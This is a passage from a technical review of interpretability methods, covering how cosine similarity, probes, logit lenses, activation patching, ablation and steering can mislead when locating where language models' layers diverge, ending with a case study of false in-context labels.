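In the two-coordinate example, nearly all the similarity comes from the 10 that both states share. Real states are like this to some degree, because the vectors at a layer tend to point in a similar direction, a property called anisotropy. If $(10, 0)$ is the average over many prompts, subtracting it leaves $(0, 0.1)$ and $(0, -0.1)$, and the cosine drops from 0.9998 to $-1$. The average must include other prompts, because subtracting the mean of just the two states gives $-1$ for any distinct pair, however similar.

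The shared part also changes with depth. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the states for each token type and then took the mean of these averages. This overall mean grew about elevenfold in length over the layers of GPT-2 and about seventeenfold over those of Gemma-2. In GPT-2, the distance from a typical token average to the overall mean was about 0.8 times the mean's length in the early and middle layers, but only 0.3 times at the last layer. Suppose two states share only the mean, and the rest of each state is $r$ times as long as the mean and perpendicular both to it and to the rest of the other state. The cosine between the two states is then $1/(1+r^2)$, which is 0.61 for $r = 0.8$ and 0.92 for $r = 0.3$. Two prompts with nothing else in common could therefore seem to converge at the end of the network.

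Averaging over tokens makes this worse because the parts specific to each token partly cancel, while the shared part remains. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that under anisotropy, the cosine between such averages rises with text length, regardless of content. A single token can also raise the cosine. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), one early token had such large activations that the averaged states of any two words, even random ones, had a cosine of about 1.000. The study therefore excluded the first position. It also compared some results with those from untrained models of the same architecture.

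Subtracting the mean is the standard correction. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), it reduced the average cosine between cluster centres in Pythia-160M from 0.362 to 0.002. But it does not always improve the comparison that matters. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's geometry of demographic groups with survey data. Subtracting the mean raised the overall correlation at layer 17 from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered it among groups defined by the same kind of trait, which the study needed to tell apart. Raw cosines are also hard to compare across models because anisotropy varies. It ranged from 0.491 to 0.997 across the twelve models in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026).

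Straight-line distance avoids some of these problems, but it depends on vector length. If two states each grow tenfold in length over the layers and the angle between them stays the same, the distance between them also grows tenfold.

The counting example in the previous section left out the final normalisation, which causes a related problem for the lenses. It divides each state by a measure of its length, so lengthening the vector can shrink every logit. Suppose the state is $(2, 1, 0)$, where the first entry supports A and the second supports B. The raw margin is 1, and dividing by the length $\sqrt{5}$ gives 0.45. If a layer adds 10 to the third entry, the length becomes $\sqrt{105}$ and the margin falls to 0.10. The lens then shows a weaker preference for A, although the layer did not change the evidence for either answer.

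*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that the unembedding of a GPT-2 model with 768-entry vectors almost ignores about a dozen directions. Some neurons write almost exclusively to those directions, which makes the vector longer without directly changing the logits. The final layer norm then scales the whole vector down more, which shrinks the margin between two answers' logits. Pure rescaling cannot change which answer leads, so the sign of the margin is more reliable than its size. If two conditions differ in the size of the margin, it helps to recompute it with the same scale for both.

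### What the probe has learned

A probe can succeed by decoding something that merely correlates with the variable, as prompt length does with the count in lists of repeated words. The variable may then appear to be present in layers that do not contain it.

The addition study shows how hard this can be to rule out. Qwen3-4B got 86% of the digits right, so a probe that perfectly recovered the model's own output would find the right digit 86% of the time. When Wen and colleagues replaced the model's digits with those from a probe trained to predict the correct ones, accuracy rose only to 89%, and the probe corrected about a third of the errors. The states contained some information about the right digit beyond the output, but much less than the probe's overall accuracy would suggest. Scoring the probe only on the model's errors would be a fairer test.

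Models that reason in writing pose a similar problem, because a probe for the final answer may pick up the candidate that the model is about to name. To separate the two, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* used a synthetic task in which nothing superficial distinguishes the right candidate from the others. It selected 353 solutions in which Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate first but ended with the right answer. It then trained two small probes of the same design on the model's state immediately before that first candidate, one to recover the next candidate and the other to recover the final answer.

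The probe for the next candidate was right in 96.6% of cases (chance was 23.4%), while the probe for the final answer was right in only 22.1% (chance was 18.6%). Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result, with 86.7% for the next candidate and 24.0% for the final answer. When the labels were random, or the probe was applied to another position in the same text, accuracy for the next candidate fell to about chance.

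A low score might mean that the probe was too weak to detect a final answer. The study therefore added the vector of the right candidate to the states and trained the probe again. Accuracy rose to 97.5% with the vector at full strength and was 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, clearly above the accuracy on the natural states. This rules out a strong signal in the direction of the added vector, but the model could still store its answer in another direction, or only very faintly.

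The order reversed in a second setting, where Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice exam questions and the probe could draw on all the preceding tokens. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next letter mentioned did so by 23. The final answer was readable before the model had mentioned any letter. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%, so it had learned to predict the model's choice rather than the correct one. The model, task, positions and type of probe all changed between the two settings, and nobody knows which change reversed the order. An attempt to find out failed because the probes for the next mention did not train reliably on the synthetic task. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* notes that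 a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is missing.

An exploratory test suggests that the two variables also have different effects. Replacing the layer-20 state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's switched the next mention to the other candidate in 70% of cases. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. This is weak evidence about where the decision is, since the model could still work out the answer from the rest of the text. But a probe for the next mention, if mistaken for a probe for the decision, would place the decision at a layer where this swap hardly affects the final answer.

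### Top token, margin and KL divergence

Even with a perfect lens, the layer at which a difference appears depends on the metric. Suppose there are two candidates, and the logit margin for A stays at $+4$ under one prompt but declines under another. The KL divergence in the table compares the second prompt's distribution with the first's, using natural logarithms.

| Layer | Margin, first prompt | Margin, second prompt | KL divergence | Top token, second prompt |
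|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +4 | +4 | 0 | A |
| 22 | +4 | +2 | 0.07 | A |
| 24 | +4 | +0.5 | 0.39 | A |
| 26 | +4 | −2 | 2.00 | B |

The margin has already made a third of its total change by layer 22. A KL divergence threshold of 0.1 places the difference at layer 24, and a rule based on the top token places it at layer 26. In a real vocabulary, KL divergence can also be the first of the three to change, because it includes every token and may rise with a difference in punctuation or formatting long before the two answers separate.

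Busigin and Pinter show how much the choice of measure can matter. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They took the output of the attention heads in layer 1, counting from 0, from a split word that the model handled well and inserted it into a run on one that it handled badly. This closed 42% of the performance gap as measured by how often the top prediction matched that for the intact word, 46% for the top five predictions, 53% for the cosine between states, and 60% for KL divergence. If we assigned a process to the first layer where a patch closes half the gap, layer 1 would qualify by only the last two measures.

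For a question about two answers, A and B, the margin between them is usually the best measure because it is continuous and ignores other tokens. The top token should be reported too, since the margin means little if the lens ranks another token far above both.

### The last layer

The last layer is a poor place to compare the whole states of two runs, even though the output depends only on that layer. Busigin and Pinter ran split and intact words through twelve models from eight families, recorded the cosine between the two states at every layer, and correlated it with how similar the model's predictions were. In every model, the correlation rose with depth, peaked near the second-to-last layer, and dropped sharply at the last. In Llama-2-7B, the rank correlation at the peak was $-0.86$ with KL divergence, $0.71$ with overlap in the top five predictions, and $0.45$ with agreement on the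 top prediction.

They attribute the drop to the last layer reshaping its states for next-token prediction, citing the sharp change in covariance that Belrose and colleagues had found there. The growing shared direction may also contribute, because small differences hardly change a cosine dominated by that direction but can still affect the unembedding's output.

If the curves for two conditions agree through the middle layers and separate only at the end, the last layer may be processing the conditions differently, or it may be moving all states apart for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour. Running the same measurement on pairs of prompts that get the same answer can help distinguish these cases. If their curves also separate, the separation does not explain the difference in behaviour. Reporting the second-to-last layer beside the last also helps, because a difference that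 is already clear there was not produced by the last layer.

### Information at earlier positions

Most layer-by-layer curves follow only the last token position, where the model produces its answer. Two runs can look identical at this position while differing at an earlier one. They will then seem to diverge at the layer where attention carries the difference to the last position.

Split words are a simple case. When a word is split into "po" and "or", the state at the second token starts as the vector for "or" alone. In Llama-2-7B, attention heads in layer 1 add the information about "po", which was in the input from the start. The delay depends on the architecture. In Llama-2 and five other models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention access to the distance between tokens, the two tokens of a word were mostly combined within one to three layers. In the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and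 OPT models, which learn a vector for each absolute position, this took five to ten layers, and the state at the first token remained essential through layers 5 to 8. Someone who looked only at the last position would conclude that information about the whole word enters these models much later than it does.

In longer words, the tokens in between also pass information along. Busigin and Pinter replaced the states at these positions with states from a failed run that had the same tokens there. At layer 2, this lowered similarity to the intact word by 9% for three-token words and 21% for five-token words. So a difference may appear at a position where the token is the same in both conditions.

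In written reasoning, the choice of position can matter more than the choice of layer. In the solutions to the synthetic task, the same kind of probe recovered the final answer in 18% of cases sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before. Two tokens after the answer, the rate was back to 39%. Probing only a sentence earlier would therefore make the answer seem absent, even though it is easy to decode just before the model writes it.

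Matching curves at the last position are not enough to support a readout-stage account, because the conditions may already differ at earlier positions. Repeating the measurement where the conditions could first differ, such as at the end of a misleading example or a user's remark, can show whether they do.

### Choosing and comparing layers

A layer-by-layer analysis also involves many tests. If a study tested 32 layers at the 5% level and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so the real figure is lower, but if a layer is chosen because it had the largest effect, the estimate of that effect will still tend to be too high. For its exam questions, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* fixed two layers in advance and widened its confidence intervals to allow for both. Choosing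 the layer on one set of prompts and testing it on another would serve the same purpose.

Comparing models also requires deciding which layers correspond, and the split words show that neither layer number nor relative depth is a reliable guide. In the Pythia models with 16, 24 and 32 layers, the state at the last position contained most of what was needed to reconstruct the word by layer 3. That is 19%, 13% and 9% of the way through the network, so a plot by relative depth would make the models with more layers appear to finish earlier. The OPT models reached this point at layer 7 of 24 and layer 10 of 32, which are similar relative depths (29% and 31%) but different layer numbers.

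*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) computes CKA for every pair of layers, one from each model, which avoids having to choose which layers to match. One of its summary scores averages over all pairs, which is suitable for measuring overall similarity but discards information about depth. To locate a difference, one would need to keep the whole grid of CKA values or align the models by a step that both demonstrably perform, for example by matching the layers where each has reconstructed a word split across tokens.

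| Confound | Likely error | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The difference lies in a direction that the unembedding does not read | Too late | Add a linear probe, then intervene on its direction |
| High overall similarity hides a small, decisive difference | Too late | Measure along directions that later layers use, and compare with pairs from one condition |
| Shared direction, vector length or normalisation | Either way | Subtract a mean taken over many prompts; use one scale for both conditions |
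| The probe reads a correlate or the next word | Usually too early | Train a probe for the competing variable at the same position; shuffle labels; plant a known signal |
| The measure has a threshold or includes irrelevant tokens | Either way | Report the margin, top token and KL divergence together |
| The last layer reshapes all states | Too late | Compare prompts that get the same answer; report the last layer but one |
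| Only the last position was measured | Too late | Probe and patch earlier positions |
| The layer was chosen after the results, or models differ in depth | Either way | Fix the layer in advance or test it on new prompts; compare all pairs of layers |

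## Which interventions can separate the two accounts?

Probes and lenses read a model's activations without changing them, so they cannot show that later layers use the detected information. Interventions change part of the computation to test how that affects the answer. The two common kinds are activation patching, which Busigin and Pinter used on split words, and ablation, which removes a component's output.

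### How patching works

Patching starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the model's activations on the first prompt, then runs the model on the second and overwrites some of its activations with the saved ones. The remaining layers run as usual, and the researcher measures how far the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give this example in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and stress that patching can only find what differs between the prompts. Patching between the Colosseum prompt and its Italian translation would show where the model represents the language of the text, but not where it represents the landmark.

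A common measure is the share of the gap in the logit margin $m$ that the patch closes:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{destination}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{destination}}}$$

*Test, then Route* (2026) studies how models carry out conditional rules given in the prompt. It uses this measure and also counts how often the answer flips. A flip counts only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 30% of the probability. Without that condition, a patch that wrecks the output could be counted as reversing the decision.

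Copying activations from a working run into a failing one tests whether they are enough to restore the right answer. Copying activations from the failing run into the working one tests whether the right answer depends on the activations they replace. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the results can differ. If the right answer requires two components, A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, but corrupting A breaks the answer. If either component is enough, restoring A works, but corrupting it has no effect because B is still intact. A null result in one direction therefore doesn't rule a component out.

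In the counting case, copying the whole last-position vector from the comma run transfers both the count and the format, so a late enough patch should correct the answer under either account. Copying the count alone should correct it only if the space run holds a wrong count. But a null result could also mean that the copied component has no influence on any answer.

### Patches that succeed by construction

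Within one model, replacing the states at every position after any layer with those from a source run reproduces the source's output exactly, because the later layers receive identical inputs. After the last layer, replacing only the last position's state does the same, since only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain. The success of such a last-layer patch is therefore guaranteed and cannot separate the two accounts, including in experiments on models that give in to a user's wrong opinion.

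If two prompts end in the same token at the same position, patching the last position at each layer in turn gives a curve that must start at 0 and end at 1. Before the first layer, the vectors at that position are identical, so the patch changes nothing. After the last layer, the patch transfers the whole output. Only the location and shape of the rise are therefore informative.

The rise shows the layer by which the decision has reached the last position, but the model may have made it at another position in an earlier layer. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) therefore combines this patch with its complement. On prompts that ask for the sum of two numbers, it copies either the last token's vector or the vectors at all other positions from a source prompt, and counts a success only if the model outputs the source prompt's sum. If the last-position patch starts to succeed at layer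 16 and the other patch stops succeeding there, then the sum, or the information that determines it, reached the last position around that layer. The model could have added the numbers there, or at an earlier token several layers before.

A late patch also carries over the results of earlier layers' computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". In a run on random words, restoring the neuron's output is enough to restore the answer, even though the neuron needs the head to produce that output. Likewise, correcting a miscount with a late patch does not show that the late layers caused the miscount.

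Some patching curves do not show where a difference arises. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patching a single layer of StableLM-2 1.6B gave full recovery at every layer and overshot on control items. Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B gave a null result. The paper notes that this does not prove the process is spread over many components, since a single-layer patch could also miss a localised process.

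The choice of measure matters here too. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) patched states between 48 pairs of runs to study how a model acts on its conversation partner's expertise. The overlap between the top five predicted tokens with and without the patch fell from 0.97 for patches at the first layers to about 0.67 at layer 32. The study attributes the small effect of early patches to the additive residual stream rather than to early layers being decisive. But the KL divergence between the two predictions was only around $10^{-8}$, so presumably most of the changes in the top five were among very unlikely tokens.

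### Varying the value and the context

To find out whether a component matters at all, we can test it where the model succeeds. Take lists of seven and nine words, each with commas and with spaces, and suppose the model counts correctly only with commas. If a vector $u$ of length 1 carries the count at layer $k$, we can exchange that part of the state and leave the rest alone:

$$h' = h_{\text{destination}} + \big[(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{destination}})\cdot u\big]\,u$$

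We insert the counts from the comma runs, first nine and then seven, into a comma run and a space run, and each time record the logit of "9" minus the logit of "7". If the later layers use this component, the difference will be higher with nine than with seven. The two accounts make different predictions about whether this also happens with spaces, and whether inserting the right count then produces the right answer.

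Suppose the margin is $m = gx + b$, where $x$ is $+1$ for a count of nine and $-1$ for seven, $g$ is how strongly the later layers use the count, and $b$ is a push that comes from the format. With commas, $g = 3$ and $b = 0$, so the margin is $+3$ or $-3$. At least three faults could make the model answer "7" when nine words are separated by spaces:

| Fault with spaces | Own count $x$ | $g$ | $b$ | Margin before | After inserting nine | After inserting seven |
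|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The count is wrong | −1 | 3 | 0 | −3 | +3 | −3 |
| Later layers ignore the count | +1 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Later layers add a bias | +1 | 3 | −5 | −2 | −2 | −8 |

Only the wrong count is a fault in the representation, and inserting the right count corrects the answer. With the bias, the margin differs by 6 between the two inserted counts, exactly as it does with commas, but the answer is "7" both times. Someone who recorded only the answer would wrongly conclude that the later layers ignore the count.

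The results can therefore form four patterns. If the margin changes with the inserted count in both contexts, the later layers use that count in both. Inserting the correct count into the failing run then shows whether the run failed because its own count was wrong or because the later layers are biased.

If the margin follows the inserted count with commas but not with spaces, the result supports a readout-stage account, provided that a probe finds the right count in the space run. If the probe finds a wrong count there, both stages have failed. The probe should be trained only on comma lists. Otherwise, its success would not rule out that the two formats store the count in different directions, in which case the later layers may not recognise the inserted vector.

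If the margin follows in neither context, the test does not distinguish the accounts. The probe may have found a correlate such as prompt length, or the model may have another copy of the count elsewhere. It would be odd for the margin to follow only with spaces, but this could happen if the comma run has two copies of the count, either of which is enough on its own, and the space run has only one.

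*Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* reports a version of this test that changes the input instead of an internal component. Its models answered questions about two objects, but training left out every question about the right-hand object's shape. In the two variants that receive each object's features as separate codes, when the trained question asked for the left-hand shape, changing that shape always changed the answer to match. On the untrained question, the answer matched the right-hand shape in only 18% to 22% of cases, slightly below chance, and the wrong, left-hand shape in 71% to 86%. The output therefore followed the queried object only on the trained question, although a probe could decode the right answer on the untrained one. The models have a single layer, so there are no middle layers to compare with late ones, and a change to the input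 reaches every position at once.

The inserted vector might also carry the answer rather than the variable. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a set of tests for claims about attention heads, controls for this by copying the heads' activity between two kinds of prompt pairs. In one, the prompts match in template, items and answer format but require different computations. In the other, the prompts have the same answer but require different computations to produce it. If the same-answer pairs move the output as much as the others, the patch has only made an answer more likely. For the count, one could insert the component from a sum that equals nine. If that works as well as inserting the component from a list of nine words, the component may hold only the token "9".

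### Swapping states between two checkpoints

When activations are patched from one model into another, copying every position no longer guarantees that the output transfers, because the weights after the patch differ. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used this kind of patching on open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a language model into an assistant. The models had to judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. Probes separated human from AI text well, but the models' answers separated them poorly and often ranked them the wrong way round. On average, post-training made the answers worse.

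In two models with checkpoints from each stage of training, the change appeared during fine-tuning on example dialogues. Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other and found that the weights responsible were in the early layers. He then patched states between the checkpoints and found that, from the middle of the network onwards, the states at the positions after the text (the question and the answer cue) carried the change, while those of the text itself did not. In lower layers, the text's states contributed in one of the two models.

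Laubrock calls this a change in readout, meaning a change in how the model uses its representation of the text to answer. But if "readout" means only the late layers, the change comes before it, because the states at the question already differ by mid-depth. A probe on the text would support a readout-stage account, but a probe on the question might not.

Training can also have the opposite effect. When models judged whether negated statements were true, probes recovered the truth almost perfectly throughout, but several base models did not use it in their answers. Post-training repaired this, and by mid-depth the repair was again at the positions after the statement. In lower layers, the hidden states at the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models that Laubrock traced.

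These swaps replace the states themselves. Other studies replace the key/value cache, the stored vectors through which later positions attend to earlier ones.

### Why ablation can mislead

Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, with its average over many prompts, or with its output on an unrelated prompt (resample ablation). Ablating the late component that writes the wrong answer does not separate the two accounts, because such a component exists under both accounts. If the middle layers hold a wrong count, something still has to write it into the output, and removing that component will lower the wrong answer's score just as it would if the count had been right.

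Removing a late MLP that causes a wrong answer may not restore the right one. Suppose the right answer is "10", and before the MLP, "10" has a score of 2, "14" a score of 1 and "12" a score of 2.5. The MLP adds 3 to "14", so the model answers "14". Without the MLP, it answers "12", which is also wrong. This possibility matters when interpreting Venkatesh's ablation of the late MLP in the miscounting model.

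Later layers also change their outputs when an earlier layer is ablated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared how much a layer's output directly adds to the logit of the model's top answer (its direct effect) with how much ablating the layer lowers that logit (its total effect). For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because later layers also lose part of their input. In their examples, a later attention layer added more to the logit than before, and late MLPs that normally lower it did so less. Together, such changes restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers.

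In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. They found that repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution, so that removing the head improved the prediction. They attributed perhaps 30% of the repair to the final normalisation, because removing a head tends to shorten the state, which raises the remaining logits.

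Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, give an exact account of this for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the logit margin compares the two names:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the contribution lost with the ablated heads, and $H$ is the drop in the margin at the output. $R$ is the amount the model regains because some heads that normally suppress the name it is about to predict suppress it less. $B$ is the change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation.

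For a loss of $D = 0.5$, Pythia-410M regained about 0.55, so its margin rose slightly. Pythia-12B regained about 0.12 and kept a drop of 0.38. Ablation would make the heads look useless in the small model and important in the large one, although the lost contribution was the same. The same could happen between two contexts in one model. If the suppressing heads are more active with commas than with spaces, ablating equal contributions will have unequal effects.

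Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this repair is mostly not a reaction to damage. In four models judging whether statements are true, they traced just over half of the verdict margin to one or two neurons per model. They moved these neurons in steps from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one, and measured the contributions of 81 directions that later components write. The contributions of 68 changed roughly linearly with the neurons' signal. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights, which oppose the signal even in the undisturbed model. Ablation removes the signal they oppose, so they seem to be repairing damage.

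Rushing and Nanda had thought a single mechanism was unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues tested mainly one task and chose the 81 directions for their link to words for truth and falsity, so their account may not explain the noise in ordinary text. But if their account holds even in part, a late component that opposes the right answer in a failing run is not necessarily the cause of the failure, because it may oppose the right answer just as much when the model succeeds. Researchers therefore need to compare the component's contribution across contexts.

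Ahmad and colleagues also show that ablations differ in strength in ways that researchers do not control. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on a true statement and 8 on the false one. Setting the neuron to the midpoint, 9, removes the difference. Setting it to zero does much more than that, because it puts the activation nine times as far from the midpoint as the false statement does.

Even without an intervention, later layers undo part of what earlier ones write. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the cosine between neighbouring layers' additions averaged around −0.2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. An effect measured directly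 after a patched layer may therefore be much smaller one layer later.

### Reading without control

In behavioural economics, the realisation effect is the finding that people take more risk after a loss that is still open on paper than after one they have settled. *Representation Without Control* looked for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B by subtracting the average layer-18 state for open outcomes from the average for settled ones, using 756 matched pairs of prompts. The settled version lay further along the resulting direction in 91% of another 756 pairs, and in 81% of 324 pairs that asked the model to choose a wager or an investment risk.

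The study then added this direction to the last token's state while the model chose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the wager was zero at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when the model was steered towards "settled" and by 12 francs when it was steered towards "open". If the direction controlled the wager, one of these should have raised it and the other lowered it. In the unsteered runs, the difference between matched prompts along this direction was almost unrelated to the difference in their wagers (a correlation of 0.07).

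This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the wagers ignore the variable, because steering had little effect even on a question about the variable itself. In a check where the model had to classify each scenario as realised or on paper, steering with a slightly different version of the direction raised the share of "realised" answers only from 14% to 20% when applied one way and lowered it to 12% when applied the other way. Steering also changed only the last token at one layer, so later attention heads could still fetch the information from earlier positions.

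The probe's 91% result therefore supports neither account of Gemma's wagers. A late-readout account requires a variable that the behaviour depends on. The probe cannot show that the wagers depend on this one, and the steering cannot rule it out. A two-by-two test would require a context in which the wagers do follow the variable, and the study did not find one.

In the next case, steering does work, but not best at the layer where a probe does. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotion in three models that take text, sound and images. At each layer, they trained probes to recognise five emotions. They also added a vector for one emotion, 12% as long as the state, and had a separate classifier judge the text that the model wrote. The layers in this table count from 0:

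| Model | Number of layers | Best layer to probe | Best layer to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

In Qwen, steering towards joy at layer 27 raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, the same as a random vector did. The rise was 0.15 at layer 18 and 0.55 when four layers were steered together. The 26-fold gap that Wang and colleagues emphasise is between the four layers together and layer 27 alone. Between layers 18 and 27 the gap is about sevenfold, and with only 30 prompts, the confidence interval for layer 18 just includes zero. In a larger sweep of all layers, the rise was 0.19 at layer 18 and almost zero in the last three layers.

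Part of this mismatch is expected. Layer 27 is Qwen's last, so no later layer can build on a vector added there, while a probe there can use everything earlier layers have written. The logit lens also showed the emotion word jumping to the top of the vocabulary ranking at layer 23, and steering of this strength may come too late after that. Probing could therefore peak at a later layer than steering even if the model used one representation of emotion throughout. In MiniCPM the order is reversed, but steering that model towards joy at four layers barely worked (0.02), so its best steering layer means little.

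A probe that separated two conditions most clearly at layer 27 of Qwen would not show that the difference arises in the readout. The steering results suggest that the emotion of the text depends more on states around layers 17 to 20. But the best layer to steer isn't necessarily where a natural difference arises either, since it is only the layer where an added vector most influences the output.

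*Steerable but Not Decodable* reports that function vectors, which are added to a model's residual stream to make it perform a task, often work even when the logit lens does not show the answer. The layers where these vectors worked best largely overlapped with those where patching transferred the task between differently worded prompts. In the base version of Llama, patching worked best at layers 12 to 18. Agreement between two interventions is better evidence of which layers matter than a lens reading, but patching one layer at a time can miss effects. It recovered 28% to 30% of answers on average in the Llama models and only 10% in Gemma, although function vectors steered Gemma more accurately. The study suggests that the effect is spread over many layers in Gemma.

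## Why do false examples turn a right answer wrong in late layers?

A language model can pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt. If the examples are wrong, its answers tend to be wrong too. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) decoded the answer at every layer and found that models often did better partway through the network than at the end. Several later studies of late divergence use the same design.

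### Correct and false labels

Each prompt contained up to 40 short labelled texts, followed by a new text to classify. In one version, all the labels were correct. In the other, each class had a fixed wrong label, so every vegetable might be labelled "sport" and every sport "animal". A model could therefore learn the rule behind the false labels.

Halawi and colleagues tested eleven models with up to 20 billion parameters, including GPT2-XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, four Pythia models and Llama-2-7B. They used 14 datasets, on tasks such as sentiment, hate speech and news topics, and a toy dataset called Unnatural. They sampled 1,000 prompts for each model and dataset. Models often favour one label whatever the text, so the researchers compared each label's probability with its usual level. With two classes, they counted an answer as right if the correct label's probability was above its median over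 the dataset.

With 40 examples, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) was 28 percentage points less accurate when the labels were false than when they were correct. The gap was 15 points when the labels were random and 12 when half of them were false. GPT-J's errors partly followed the false rule. On the nine datasets with more than two classes, it chose that rule's label twice as often with 40 falsely labelled examples as with none.

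### The critical layer

Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the last position at every layer. Accuracy tended to rise with depth when the labels were correct, while with false labels it changed similarly at first and then fell. They defined the critical layer as the one where the gap between the two accuracies first reaches half its final value. This happened between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, around layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B.

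GPT-J has 28 layers and the other two have 32, so these critical layers lie 28% to 53% of the way through the network, not "near the end". By definition, half of the gap is already present at the critical layer, so the curves must begin to separate at or before it.

Halawi and colleagues call the fall in accuracy in later layers "overthinking". With false labels, GPT-J was more accurate on all but one dataset when stopped after layer 16 than when run in full, and Llama-2-7B was more accurate on all 14 when stopped after layer 19. But stopping at a layer is the same operation as reading it with the logit lens, so this is not independent evidence. In a more informative test, Halawi and colleagues zeroed only the attention heads or only the MLPs after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with standard errors of about 1.5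 points.

| Model and labels | Whole model | Stopped early | Late heads zeroed | Late MLPs zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, false | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J, correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL, false | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL, correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX, false | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

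In GPT-J, zeroing the late heads recovered almost exactly as much accuracy as stopping early, while zeroing the late MLPs recovered almost none. The same pattern was weaker in GPT2-XL. In GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three, no intervention raised accuracy with false labels by more than one standard error.

The table also shows that stopping early leaves 16 of the 28 points of the gap in GPT-J, 9 of 12 in GPT2-XL, and nearly the whole gap in GPT-NeoX. So in all three models, most of the difference between the prompts arises before the layers that Halawi and colleagues removed. Some of it may come from correct examples helping rather than false ones hurting, since the gap includes both effects.

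### Heads that copy labels

The search for the heads responsible started from induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes as attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head attends to B and makes it more likely as the next token. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that match the class of a text rather than an exact token. When the new text is "beet", such a head attends to the false label "sport" after the earlier examples "tomato", "garlic" and "kale".

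They scored each head by how selectively it does this:

$$\mathrm{PM} = \sum_{i:\,c_i = c} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i:\,c_i \neq c} a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention from the new text to the label of example $i$, $c_i$ is that example's true class, $c$ is the true class of the new text, and $K$ is the number of labels. Suppose there are three classes, and a head puts 0.5 of its attention on the labels of examples from the new text's class and 0.1 on the labels of examples from each of the other two classes. Its score is $0.5 - 0.2/2 = 0.4$. A head that divides its attention evenly among the classes scores zero.

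The scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers. Halawi and colleagues zeroed the five GPT-J heads with the highest scores on Unnatural, about 1% of the model's heads. On the 14 other datasets, this closed 39% of the accuracy gap on average and lowered accuracy with correct labels by 1.3 points. Zeroing five random heads barely helped. The five chosen heads also raised the logit of the false label by 6.5 more than that of the correct one, whereas the average difference for random sets of five was $-0.04$. The heads were chosen on a toy task but also affected results on real ones, so they are probably a general mechanism.

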